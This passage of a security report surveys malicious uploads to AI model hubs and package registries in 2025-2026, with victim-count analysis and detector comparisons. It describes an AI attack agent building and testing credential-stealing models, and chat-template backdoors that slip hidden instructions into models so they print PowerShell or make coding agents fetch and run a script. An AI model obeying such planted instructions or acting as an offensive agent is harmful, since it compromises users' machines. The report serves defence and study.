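| nullifAI | 2025 | Loading a pickle | Opened a reverse shell |
| Copy of Privacy Filter | May 2026 | Running a script from the repository | Stole passwords and wallets |
| Fake Qwen2 models | October 2026 | Loading a model with the custom-code flag set | Mined cryptocurrency |
| ARTEX agent's models | November 2026 | Mainly loading a model with the custom-code flag set | Stole keys and passwords from servers |
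| Mir2k's models | November 2026 | Running a command that the model printed | Gave the attacker remote control, stole passwords |
| timdedid's models | November 2026 | A coding agent obeying a hidden instruction | Unknown |

### Pickles that opened a reverse shell

In 2025 researchers reported two models that used the pickle format to run code, with a technique they called nullifAI. The attacker uploaded them to Hugging Face as PyTorch models, and each contained code to open a reverse shell. The hub's security checks did not flag either as unsafe, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*. PyTorch normally stores a model as a ZIP archive, but the attacker had compressed these files differently. Two scanners found no problem in the file the researchers examined, and a third apparently did not recognise it as a pickle.

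The compression also made the attack less likely to succeed, because PyTorch's standard loading function could not open the files. A victim would have had to unpack them first, and few people would do that for an unknown model. The researchers thought the model looked like a proof of concept for the method, which may explain why the attacker accepted this drawback.

The blog post *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198) describes a pickle upload from March 2026 that posed as a small version of Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The upload's configuration file specified Qwen2's design, and the model file used an older layout that PyTorch could open but the scanners could not read. Hugging Face showed each scan as either finding no issue or still queued.

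Both attacks work only if the victim loads the file without PyTorch's default restrictions, so an attacker targeting people with up-to-date software usually needs another way to run code.

### A copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

One way to attack people through a shared model is to ask them to run a program. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). An account called Open-OSS then published its own "privacy-filter" on Hugging Face. Publishing under a name that people easily mistake for a trusted one is called typosquatting. The attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and kept the link to OpenAI's real documentation.

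The copy reached the top of Hugging Face's list of trending repositories. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), it collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. All but ten of the likes came from accounts whose names followed one of two patterns, one being a first and last name followed by three digits.

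The attackers had changed one important part of OpenAI's description so that it told users to download the whole repository and start a script. The script first ran fake training code to look like a normal program for loading a model. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it. The attackers could change the payload by editing the text on that site, so someone who examined the repository later could not be sure what earlier victims had received.

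On Linux and macOS the command failed silently. On Windows it requested administrator rights, set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore the payload, and then started an infostealer. The infostealer targeted browser passwords and cookies, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and login details for other servers, and it took screenshots. HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the script on Windows to treat the computer as fully compromised, wipe it and replace every password and key it held.

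The safetensors format and the custom-code flag don't protect against this attack, because they limit what can happen when a library loads a model, and here the user ran the harmful program directly. Many legitimate projects have users run a setup script, so the request probably didn't look strange.

The same attackers had apparently been active for about two weeks. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a nearly identical script. Another account had uploaded them all on 24 April under the names of well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Some of the suspicious accounts that liked the Privacy Filter copy also followed this uploader. The copy was still online when HiddenLayer first announced its findings on 7 May, but Hugging Face had removed it by the following day.

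### Fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency

A campaign that began in September 2026 targeted servers rather than personal computers. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab, reports findings by the security company Pluto Security. Pluto found 31 malicious repositories, which the attacker had published through seven Hugging Face accounts and disguised as small Qwen2 test models. The attacker hoped to reach people who run models on their own servers with graphics cards, using the programs Xinference and GPUStack.

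A victim had to load one of these models with the custom-code flag set. The attacker's Python code then ran before the software loaded any weights. The most popular repository, qwen2-tiny, didn't contain a model. Victims would presumably have noticed this, but by then the payload was already running.

The payload installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. It disguised this program as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever it stopped, and removed any rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. A later version included a script that could break out of a container and take over the host server. Deleting the miner may not be enough to clean a server, because the attacker could still have another way in.

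Pluto discovered the first group of repositories because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. After complaints, Hugging Face and the Chinese model hub ModelScope removed the accounts. Within days the attacker published 19 more repositories. Hugging Face later blocked qwen2-tiny, but when the article came out on 31 October, a copy under another account was still available. Hugging Face's automatic scanners had raised no alarm because they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats and did not detect what the Python code would do.

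There is some evidence of real harm. Pluto estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000 in a cryptocurrency called Pearl. The researchers also saw nine machines, probably all in one computing cluster, begin mining at the same moment. The machines stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

### An AI agent that exposed its own keys

On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published a model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned. The name suggested an adapted version of a small Llama model from Meta, but its files contained code for stealing credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes the investigation by JFrog, a software security company. JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent designed to attack computer systems, had built, uploaded and tested the model.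 Nobody has identified the person who directed it.

The upload could run its payload in three ways: through Python files if the user set the custom-code flag, through two malicious pickles, or through a chat template that tried to escape its sandbox. Current versions of PyTorch block the pickles by default, and Transformers sandboxes the template, so the custom-code flag was the main danger for users with up-to-date software. But some servers process chat templates without a sandbox, and the template could have worked there too.

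The payload ran on the agent's own machine fourteen seconds after the upload. This was apparently a test, but the machine held real credentials, including an OpenAI key and a database password. The payload collected these and the agent's task list and saved them in the attacker's Hugging Face repository, where JFrog's researchers could read them. The task list showed that the agent was also running a phishing server.

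The account then published nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how one piece of loading software would handle them. Five hours after the first model, it published another, mistral-7b-utterance, under a new account name. This one had no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning about it. Its code searched for settings and folders that seem to belong to a particular model-serving system, so the attacker may have had a specific target.

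Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day. The only stolen data JFrog found was the attacker's own, so there is no known victim. But the case shows that an attacker with an AI agent can publish, test and revise a malicious model in one afternoon.

Sending stolen data to Hugging Face also helps hide the theft, because a server that runs models is expected to contact the hub. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it. This restriction would have stopped the theft even if the payload ran.

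### Two models with a hidden program

Three days later, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported five malicious GGUF models. Düzgün had found them for the security site malspark by scanning every public model on Hugging Face. Two came from the account Mir2k and three from timdedid. All five repositories advertised "uncensored" or similar models, which are altered to refuse fewer requests. The original developers seldom publish such versions, so people who want one often have to trust an uploader they don't know.

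Mir2k's two files contained working language models, but the attacker had added a Windows program called ollie after the weights in each file. Software such as llama.cpp and LM Studio reads only the parts of a GGUF file that the header points to, so it ignored the extra data and the model ran normally. A safetensors file can't hide a program this way, because its loader rejects a file with leftover data.

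The chat templates were harmless when Mir2k uploaded the files, but on 26 November the attacker replaced both. The new templates instructed the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the command language built into Windows. Users couldn't see this instruction in the chat window. If a user copied and ran the PowerShell line, it found the model file on the disk, extracted the hidden program and started it.

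Until the change, the program was only unused data, because neither the model nor the software running the model could start it. Because the change came later, anyone who read the templates in the first few days would have found nothing wrong with them. A check at upload can't detect an instruction that the attacker adds afterward, so users need to check each new version of a model.

People who downloaded a model before the change had the hidden program but not the instruction, which they would get only if they or their software fetched the new version. *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* (黃), an article on the Hong Kong news site HK01, describes the delay as a plan to attract users with clean files and attack once there were enough of them. Düzgün's account contradicts the claim that the files were clean, since they contained the program from the beginning. The plan would also have worked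 badly against people who never updated their copy. The delay more likely helped the attacker by letting the models gather downloads before they contained anything obviously suspicious.

Mir2k seems to have been improving the attack. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the attacker changed the templates twice on 26 November. The first version of the command searched for the model only in the Downloads folder, and the second searched all of the user's folders. Programs for running models often store them elsewhere, so the first version would have failed on many computers.

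Even then, the user had to run the command, because the model could only print it and a confined template could not run it either. Someone who had asked for help with Windows might well run a line of PowerShell at the top of the answer, though someone who had asked for a recipe would probably find it very odd. Nobody has measured how many users ran the command.

If the program started, it could record what the victim typed, take screenshots, use the webcam and steal passwords saved in Chrome, Edge and Brave. It could also target two kinds of cryptocurrency wallet and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. Düzgün worked out these abilities by analysing the program's code, which does not show whether any of them were used on a victim.

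Reports disagree about when Mir2k uploaded the models. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) gives 22 and 24 November, while HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* gives 14 and 16 November. The earlier dates are almost certainly wrong, because Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), which summarises Düzgün's findings, reports that the account was created only on 22 November. The templates were therefore harmless for about four days in one case and two in the other.

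On its first day, the account also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected other developers to release, such as Qwen4-27B. The attacker may have planned to fill them when interest in the real models peaked, much as the Privacy Filter copy appeared within weeks of OpenAI's release.

### Three models aimed at coding agents

The three timdedid repositories held identical copies of a small Qwen3 model with about 1.7 billion parameters. They contained no hidden program. When a message included the words "What is", which begin many ordinary questions, their chat template added a fake system instruction for the model to download a script from the internet and run it in a hidden window.

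In a simple chat program, this instruction has no effect on the computer because the model can only produce text. It becomes dangerous when the model is used in a coding agent, which lets it run commands. The agent must have access to PowerShell and either permission to act without asking or a user who approves the command. The model must also follow the instruction, which such a small model might not do reliably. If all these conditions hold, the victim only has to ask a question to trigger the attack.

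Düzgün could not recover the script from the website where the attacker had stored it, so its purpose is unknown. ThreatRoundup describes the website as a hacked WordPress site, which suggests that its owner was not involved in the attack.

Security researchers had predicted attacks of this kind. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF chat templates in July 2025, and Fogel and colleagues later tested them on many models. Pillar also warned that a repository could display a clean template online while the file that users download contains a different one. Düzgün found the method in real uploads, but no earlier report of Mir2k's combination of a program at the end of a model file and a template that activates it later.

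Users can protect themselves by replacing the template with one they have checked. Local Model Watch explains that both llama.cpp and Ollama, another program for running models locally, allow this and then ignore the template in the file. Choosing safetensors instead of GGUF doesn't remove this risk, because safetensors models also come with a chat template, usually in a separate file.

ThreatRoundup reports that neither antivirus software nor pickle scanners flagged the files while they were online. KIberblick adds that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files smaller than 2 GB, and many language models are larger.

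By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. On the same day KIberblick found a copy of timdedid's model still available from Ollama's model library. KIberblick found that the file's digital fingerprint matched the one Düzgün had published.

### Game-cheat pages that contain no model

Some harmful pages on model hubs involve no model. The fake game-cheat pages that JFrog found at the end of November 2026 were Hugging Face Spaces, web pages where developers normally demonstrate their models. According to TechRadar, 175 accounts published the 3,501 pages. The pages offered tools for cheating in Roblox, an online game popular with children.

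The link on one of these pages took visitors to a GitHub repository with more details about the tool. The attackers had set up at least 1,559 such repositories, and their accounts had given one another about 340,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. A link in the repository led to a separate website, which told visitors to copy a command into a Windows dialog box and run it. The command installed an infostealer that took browser passwords, Roblox and Steam logins, and screenshots.

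Mir2k's models and the game-cheat pages both relied on the victim to copy and run a command. But visitors to the game-cheat pages did not load a model, and most were probably not looking for one. These pages are more like the bait pages on Colab than like the other cases here.

The same attackers also created at least 201 model repositories. Some showed fake pages and others were empty. Anyone who counts malicious models on Hugging Face has to decide whether to include such repositories, because they may well be part of an attack even though they contain nothing to load.

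Hugging Face disabled the pages after JFrog reported them. The researchers think the attackers expect these removals and prepare the next batch in advance. They found signs of at least three waves, and in the latest wave the attackers created more than 1,500 repositories in 11 hours.

### What download counts say about victims

Reports about malicious models often count downloads as victims. Düzgün's title refers to more than 2,400 victims, although the article explains that Hugging Face counts "downloads, not people". KIberblick pointed out this contradiction. *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* (Fadilpašić) reports the 244,000 downloads of the Privacy Filter copy as more than 240,000 infected computers, a claim that HiddenLayer's findings do not support.

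| Case | Reported downloads | Other evidence about victims |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of Privacy Filter | About 244,000, almost certainly inflated | None published |
| Fake Qwen2 models | Over 32,000, of which 28,412 for qwen2-tiny | About $5,000 in one wallet; nine machines seen mining |
| ARTEX agent's models | No figure | No stolen data except the attacker's own |
| Mir2k's models | 1,946 by 27 November | None published |
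| timdedid's models | 482 by 27 November, and 173 on Ollama by 29 November | None published |

Attackers can inflate a download count with programs that fetch the same files repeatedly. A high count makes a repository look trustworthy and can move it up the hub's rankings. The Privacy Filter copy may have had many real visitors once it reached the top of the trending list, but the published total gives no way to tell their downloads from the fake ones.

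Even a genuine download does not always cause harm. Anyone who downloaded the Privacy Filter copy was safe if they never ran the script, or if they ran it on Linux or macOS.

The effect of downloading Mir2k's models also depended on the date. Local Model Watch reports that the five GGUF models from both accounts had 1,502 downloads when Düzgün scanned them on 26 November. One day later they had 2,428, and Mir2k's two models accounted for nearly all of the increase. Those roughly 900 downloads probably included the new template. Many of the earlier ones did not, so the people who made them had a hidden program on their computers but no command to start it.

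HK01's article gives a later total of 2,807 downloads before Hugging Face removed the models. This is plausible, since it would mean 379 more downloads in about two days. But Düzgün had published his warning by then, and some of those downloads may have come from people examining the files.

An attacker's mining income can indicate the scale of infection better than download counts do. The $5,000 that Pluto traced to the Qwen2 attacker is about 16 cents for each of the roughly 32,000 reported downloads. A server with a good graphics card would probably earn more than that within a few days of mining, so it seems unlikely that close to 32,000 servers were infected for long. The estimate is rough, because the attacker may have had other wallets and some victims may have stopped the miner within minutes. It also leaves out any harm from the reverse shells, which wouldn't show up in a mining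 wallet.

The evidence in the ARTEX case is more direct because the stolen data went to repositories that investigators could inspect, whereas most attackers send it to their own private servers. Investigators found only the attacker's own credentials there, which is a fairly good sign that the payload hadn't succeeded anywhere else.

Download counts can also understate the number of affected users, although Düzgün writes that this number can't exceed the number of downloads. A company may download a model once and distribute it to many employees through an internal store. Friends can pass a file on directly, and a copy on another hub has a separate count, as timdedid's model did on Ollama. Removing the original doesn't delete these copies, so KIberblick advises companies to search their own servers and internal stores for the five models as well.

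## Malicious packages compared with notebooks and models

A malicious model usually harms only people who chose to download it, but a malicious package can reach people who have never heard of it, because installers select most packages automatically. When a developer asks for one package, the installer also fetches the packages it requires, the packages those require, and so on. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the average npm package relies on 79 packages by other people.

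Updates also spread automatically. A list of requirements often accepts a range of versions, and the installer normally picks the newest one in the range. If an attacker publishes a poisoned version, existing users can receive it the next time they install or update, without deciding again whom to trust. One account may also be able to publish many packages, so a single stolen password or access token can be enough to poison them all.

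### torchtriton: a false copy on PyPI

PyTorch's developers publish experimental daily versions of their software, called nightly builds, on their own server. In 2022 these builds required a package named torchtriton, which was on the same server, and someone uploaded a different package to PyPI under that name. Python's installer, pip, gave the PyPI package priority, so people who used pip to install a nightly build got the wrong torchtriton. AVID, a public database of flaws in AI systems, records the case as "dependency confusion".

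The uploader didn't have to break into a PyTorch account or trick anyone with a misspelt name. PyTorch learned of the false package on 30 December 2022 and warned everyone who had used pip to install a nightly build on Linux since 25 December. The package did not affect users of the stable version.

A program in the package collected the user's name, the computer's name and its environment variables, settings that often include passwords and keys. It also read the user's SSH keys for logging in to other computers and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It sent all this to the uploader.

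The program ran only when some code imported triton, not when the package was installed. PyTorch did not import triton by default, so many people who installed the false package may have lost nothing. PyTorch's statement doesn't include estimates of how many people installed the package or ran the program.

The cloud security company Wiz (2022) reports that the uploader denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. The denial is hard to reconcile with the fact that the program took private keys, since a researcher could have proved that the trick worked by collecting only the computers' names. Victims had no way to check that the data was gone.

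PyTorch's developers switched to a dependency called pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat. They also withdrew the nightly packages that depended on torchtriton.

### Ultralytics: a poisoned release reaches Colab

Ultralytics is a Python package for running YOLO, a popular family of models that recognise objects in images. In December 2024 an attacker published four malicious versions of it in two rounds, with two clean versions from the real developers in between.

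| Version | How it reached PyPI | What started the payload | What the payload did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | The project's own automated build | Creating a YOLO model | Mined cryptocurrency on Linux and macOS |
| 8.3.43 and 8.3.44 | The developers | No payload | Nothing |
| 8.3.45 | The attacker, with a stolen token | Importing the package | Sent environment variables and a list of files to the attacker |
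| 8.3.46 | The attacker, with a stolen token | Importing the package | Mined cryptocurrency on Linux |

In the first round, the attacker exploited a weakness in how the project used GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically. The payload was added during the build, so it never appeared in the public source code, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024). Reading that code before installing the package would not have revealed the payload. TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack* reports that a user discovered the problem by comparing the package on PyPI with the code on GitHub.

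TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware* quotes a statement from Ultralytics' founder, Glenn Jocher, announcing that version 8.3.43 fixed the problem. But the attacker still had a publishing token that the developers had not cancelled. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) suggests the token may have been left over from before the project adopted a safer publishing method.

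The attack did affect people who used hosted notebooks. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) cites user reports from 5 December that Google had banned Colab users who ran the package, for "suspected abusive activity". TechTarget also mentions developers who noticed Colab blocking systems that ran YOLO. Google had presumably detected the mining. These users lost access to Colab because of code they didn't know they were running, and deleting the virtual machine does not restore that access.

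Version 8.3.45 provides more direct evidence. It sent its data to a public website for testing web messages, where the attacker's free accounts each kept only the first 100 messages. Schulz and colleagues found the addresses in the malicious code and opened the logs. Each infected machine sent two messages, so the logs covered about 50 Linux machines and 50 Macs.

| Where the code ran | Linux machines | Macs |
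|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 44 | 50 |
| Amazon SageMaker | 4 | 0 |
| Google Colab, with a graphics card | 2 | 0 |

The Linux log filled up in 43 seconds, so it mostly recorded automated systems that install packages around the clock, and it can't be used to estimate what share of all victims used notebooks. The four SageMaker machines may not have been running notebooks, because companies also use SageMaker for other machine learning work. But two Colab machines ran the malicious code within the first minute or so, which is stronger evidence than the complaints about bans.

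These Colab users seem to be the best-documented victims of malicious code in hosted notebooks, even though no one had planted anything in their notebooks. The logs don't show whether they were running their own notebooks or someone else's.

### Mastra: one account and about 140 packages

Mastra is an open-source framework for building AI agents, which its developers publish on npm as a large family of packages. In June 2026 an attacker took over one account with the right to publish the whole family. Microsoft (2026) describes how the attacker prepared the takeover with a false copy of dayjs, a popular package for handling dates:

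1. At 07:05 UTC on 16 June, the attacker published easy-day-js, which at this point contained only harmless code from the real dayjs.
2. At 01:01 on 17 June, the attacker added a malicious installation script in a new version.
3. About 20 minutes later, the attacker began to publish new versions of the Mastra packages. The only change in the main package was that it now required easy-day-js.

The requirement named the harmless version but also accepted newer ones, so npm installed the malicious version. Anyone who checked the named version would have found clean code. Mir2k's models on Hugging Face relied on a similar delay between a harmless-looking upload and a harmful update.

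Reports disagree about the size and speed of the attack. Microsoft counts more than 140 packages, SecurityWeek's *Supply Chain Security* gives 141 packages in 45 minutes, and The Hacker News' *145 Mastra npm Packages Compromised via Hijacked Contributor Account* (2026) reports as many as 145. Penligent, a security company, explains that the total depends on whether one counts package names or versions, and whether one includes easy-day-js. According to Penligent's summary of Mastra's incident report, the attacker published the packages within 25 minutes. Outside researchers saw malicious releases over about 80 minutes. Mastra noticed the attack roughly two and a half hours after it began.

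The payload ran during installation, so a developer could become a victim without using a Mastra package in a program. It looked for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet in the victim's browsers, copied the browsing history and waited for further commands. It also set itself to restart whenever the victim logged in. On some computers, the attackers later installed more persistent backdoors by hand.

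Microsoft attributes the attack with high confidence to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group that mainly steals cryptocurrency. The group seems to use this method regularly. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Amazon Links Four npm Supply-Chain Attacks to North Korea’s Sapphire Sleet* that Amazon has connected the group to four such attacks.

It is less clear whose account the attackers used. Snyk, a software security company, describes it as a former contributor's account that had never lost its publishing rights. According to Penligent's summary, Mastra's report refers to a maintainer's token. If Snyk is right, Mastra could have prevented this attack by revoking the former contributor's publishing rights.

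None of these accounts gives a number of victims, but a partial estimate exists for an earlier attack that Microsoft attributes to the same group. On 31 March 2026 attackers hijacked the account of the main developer of Axios, an npm package with about 100 million downloads a week. Help Net Security's *Axios npm packages backdoored in supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malicious versions were available for less than three hours. At the usual rate, Axios would have had about 1.7 million downloads in that time, though many would have been of older, safe versions. Wiz saw the malicious code run in 3% of the affected environments. A brief attack on a popular package can evidently reach many organisations, though most of those that use the package may escape.

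### Unchanged notebooks and stolen notebooks

Suppose a teacher published a Colab notebook in November 2024 with a cell that installed the latest version of Ultralytics. A student who opened it on 5 December would have found the file and its GitHub history unchanged. But if the malicious release was still available, running the notebook would have installed it, and the miner would have started as soon as a cell created a YOLO model.

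Someone who installed Ultralytics on a laptop in November would have kept the safe version until they updated it, but a Colab user with this install cell would have fetched the newest version in every session. However, the Colab machine and its miner soon disappeared, while a laptop could have stayed infected for months.

An author can reduce the risk by naming an exact version in the install cell, a practice called pinning. A notebook pinned to a version from November would not have installed any of the four malicious releases. Pinning a package doesn't pin its dependencies, though, so PyPI recommends also recording a digital fingerprint for each one. Few authors of short tutorials are likely to do this, and a pinned package gets no security fixes until somebody updates the notebook.

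Microsoft also recommends telling npm not to run installation scripts. This would have stopped the Mastra and Axios payloads, but not code that runs only when a program imports the package. On 14 July, Microsoft (2026) identified another npm attack, which used a payload of that kind in packages from the AsyncAPI project.

Packages can also steal from notebooks. In *Solana-Drainer Malware Steals Jupyter Notebooks and Source Code*, McCarty describes 11 malicious packages that appeared on PyPI between 4 and 24 May 2025. Most had names referring to Solana, a cryptocurrency network. The early versions stole Python files. The attackers then tried three other payloads. The last, which McCarty examined in a package called solana-live, targeted Jupyter users.

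The solana-live package was presented as a tool for looking up cryptocurrency prices. When someone used it in a notebook, it collected all the code they had run in that session and sent it to a server in Moscow. This history can reveal more than the notebook file, because it may include a password that the user typed into a cell and later deleted. McCarty had seen other malware target notebooks, but never a package whose own source code was written to steal their contents. His article mentions no confirmed victims.

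### How many packages are malicious

Guo and colleagues report that npm has over 3.57 million packages. They assembled what they describe as the largest collection of npm malware with detailed labels, containing 4,286 malicious packages in 6,420 versions. They combined five earlier research collections with versions that OSV and Snyk had listed as malicious. npm had already removed the listed versions, but the researchers recovered 4,547 of them from mirrors, sites that keep copies of the registry.

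| Stage | Versions left |
|---|---|
| All versions collected | 9,551 |
| After removing duplicates | 9,289 |
| After removing the empty placeholders that npm leaves when it deletes malware | 7,787 |
| After three experts reviewed the code | 6,420 |

The experts rejected 1,367 versions that earlier sources had labelled malicious, or about 18% of those they reviewed. Adding up the original lists would have overstated the total by almost half.

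Dividing 4,286 by 3.57 million gives about 0.12%, or one package in 830, but this is not the prevalence of malware on npm. The malicious packages accumulated over several years and npm has removed many of them, whereas 3.57 million was the registry's size at one time. The collection also omits undiscovered malware and any removed packages that no mirror had kept. PyPI's analysis of the Ultralytics attack gives no count for its own registry, but reports "an unfortunately high amount of abuse", most of it with much less impact than an attack on a popular project.

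Package counts also don't measure how many attackers there are. One group published all 11 Solana-themed packages, and attackers needed only one stolen account to poison the Mastra family. Guo and colleagues found 17,285 suspicious pieces of code in their collection, but only 5,699 were distinct, because attackers often publish the same payload under many names.

Most of the malware was simple. About 80% of the versions made no attempt to hide what they did, which the researchers attribute to the lack of compulsory scanning before publication. Nearly 82% declared an installation script, compared with 2.2% of npm packages in an earlier study they cite. The malware most often collected information about the computer and sent it to the attacker, and only 63 packages opened a reverse shell.

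The researchers then tested 11 detection tools, some in several versions, on the malware and on 7,288 popular packages that they assumed to be harmless. These results are for five of the tools:

| Tool | How it works | Malicious versions caught | Harmless packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | A language model compares the code with known malware | 93.8% | 1.5% |
| GuardDog | Rules that trace where data goes | 89.9% | 2.5% |
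| SAP, decision-tree version | Machine learning on statistics about the files | 65.6% | 0.1% |
| SocketAI | A language model judges the code alone | 44.4% | 0.7% |
| Packj, without running the package | Flags any use of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 85.5% |

Harmless and malicious packages often use the same functions. For example, the command that starts another program can look much the same whether it is used to finish an installation or steal a password. Packj treats every such command as suspicious, so it catches nearly all malware but flags so many harmless packages that it is almost useless as a filter. IntelGuard and SocketAI both used the language model GPT-4.1 mini, but IntelGuard caught more than twice as much malware. IntelGuard gave the model similar examples of known malware, while SocketAI instructed it to recheck code it had flagged as suspicious.

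The comparison may favour GuardDog slightly. To save time, the experts who decided which packages were malicious looked mainly at code that GuardDog or another tested tool, OSSGadget, had flagged. They could have overlooked harmful code that both tools missed.

Nearly half of the packages in the test were malicious, a far higher share than in a real registry. Suppose one package in 1,000 is malicious and IntelGuard scans 100,000 packages. It would catch about 94 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly flag about 1,480 harmless ones, so only 6% of its warnings would be correct. The real share could be higher, because popular packages tend to cause more false alarms than ordinary ones. Even so, people would have to check many warnings.

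Tools can also become outdated quickly. The share of malware that SAP's decision tree caught fell from about 87% to 39% between 2021 and 2023. Attackers' code had become shorter and simpler, rather than better hidden, so its statistics looked more like those of harmless packages.

### Notebooks, models and packages side by side

| | Notebooks | Models | Packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The user runs a cell, or a software flaw runs code earlier | Loading, use, or a command that the user runs | Installation, import, or use of one function |
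| Route to the user | A person finds or receives the file | A person or a program chooses it by name | Often automatic, as a requirement of another package |
| Effect of updates | Saved copies stay the same | Programs that load by name may fetch the new version | New installations and updates usually fetch the newest permitted version |
| Proof of origin | None in the file, only the host's account and history | The uploader's account on the hub | On PyPI, an optional signed record of how a release was built |
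| Scanning | Colab's warning depends on the owner, not the code | The hub scans files, with gaps | Security companies and researchers scan, usually after publication |
| Removal | The host can delete the original, but private copies remain | The hub can disable it, but other hubs may have copies | The registry can block or delete it, but mirrors and installed copies remain |
| Public records of attacks | No register | Mostly reports by security companies | Lists of names and versions that programs can check |

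Notebook users can read the code before it runs, but they lose this advantage over package users if they run all the cells at once.

Fast package updates help defenders as well as attackers. The clean Ultralytics releases reached users by the same route as the malicious ones. If a notebook's author removes a harmful cell, people who have saved a copy won't get the correction unless someone tells them about it. A malicious notebook would therefore spread more slowly than a poisoned package but could survive longer.

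The signed records on PyPI show which code repository and build system produced a release. They helped investigators work out what had happened at Ultralytics, but they would have given users only partial protection. Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 had genuine records because they came from the project's own build system. Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had none, a sign that someone had bypassed that system. PyPI expects such attacks to become less effective once installation tools check for missing records.

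Microsoft noticed a similar sign at Mastra. The project's automated system had published every earlier version of the main package, but a person using an anonymous e-mail service had uploaded the malicious one. This comparison works only if a project has a regular way of publishing. Notebook authors often upload files by hand, so a manual upload wouldn't stand out.

Model scanners caused confusion after the attack on the Ultralytics package. A user pointed out that Hugging Face's scanners had flagged several of the project's models as malicious, but Schulz and colleagues concluded that these were false alarms triggered by an ordinary function the models needed. A notebook scanner would probably have even more trouble, since normal notebooks install software, download files and run commands. An install cell in a tutorial therefore attracts less attention than an installation script in an npm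 package, where such scripts are unusual.

Registries can react quickly once someone reports a package. PyPI's administrators can quarantine a project, which prevents people from easily installing it during an investigation (PyPI, 2024). After McCarty's company reported the Solana-themed packages, a notice appeared on solana-live within an hour, and PyPI removed the packages within a day. But Guo and colleagues recovered deleted malware from mirrors, and anyone else could have done the same.

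Public records are most useful when a name and version number identify exactly one piece of software. Even then, they can contain mistakes. OSV's entry for Ultralytics, for example, lists all six versions from 8.3.41 to 8.3.46 as affected, although two of them are clean. A register of notebooks would have a more basic problem, because running a notebook changes the saved outputs and cell numbers in its file. Two people's copies of the same malicious notebook would therefore rarely have the same digital fingerprint.

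### Where the analogy with packages fails

Packages depend on other packages, but hardly any software depends on a tutorial notebook. An attacker who hijacks a notebook author's account therefore reaches only the people who open those notebooks. Notebooks have no close equivalent to the Mastra case, where a stolen account could affect developers who had never visited the project's page, or to the torchtriton case, where an installer chose between two packages with the same name.

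In another respect, a notebook's author has more power than a package's author, because the notebook's author also chooses the packages and models. A notebook is more like an installation script with a tutorial than like a package. Checking every package in the notebook against a list of known malware could still miss a harmful command in one of the cells.

The number of malicious packages is a poor guide to the number of malicious notebooks. A package attacker can reuse one payload under hundreds of names and infect automated build systems, which install packages without anyone reading the descriptions. A notebook attacker normally has to persuade a person to open a particular file and run it, which takes more effort for each victim. This could be one reason researchers have found thousands of malicious packages and no confirmed malicious notebook, but they have also searched the package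 registries far more thoroughly.

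## Large-scale studies of public notebooks

Nobody knows what share of public notebooks are malicious. To measure it, researchers would have to choose a population, such as every notebook on GitHub on a given day, and decide what counts as malicious. They would also need a way to detect malicious notebooks, including those that download their payload from elsewhere, and an estimate of how often that method is wrong. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* reports about 11 million public notebooks on GitHub alone.

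Several studies have covered millions of notebooks, but none set out to count malicious ones.

### Leaked keys and risky loading on Kaggle

In 2023 NVIDIA's AI Red Team examined code from Kaggle, a site for data science competitions that also hosts notebooks. The sample contained about 3.5 million notebooks and Python files that users had run there between April 2020 and August 2023. Many were saved versions of the same file, so the number of different notebooks was much smaller.

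The team relied mainly on two tools. TruffleHog searches files for passwords and keys and checks which ones still work. Semgrep compares code with rules that describe risky patterns. The team converted the notebooks to ordinary Python files and ran Semgrep on them with 162 rules.

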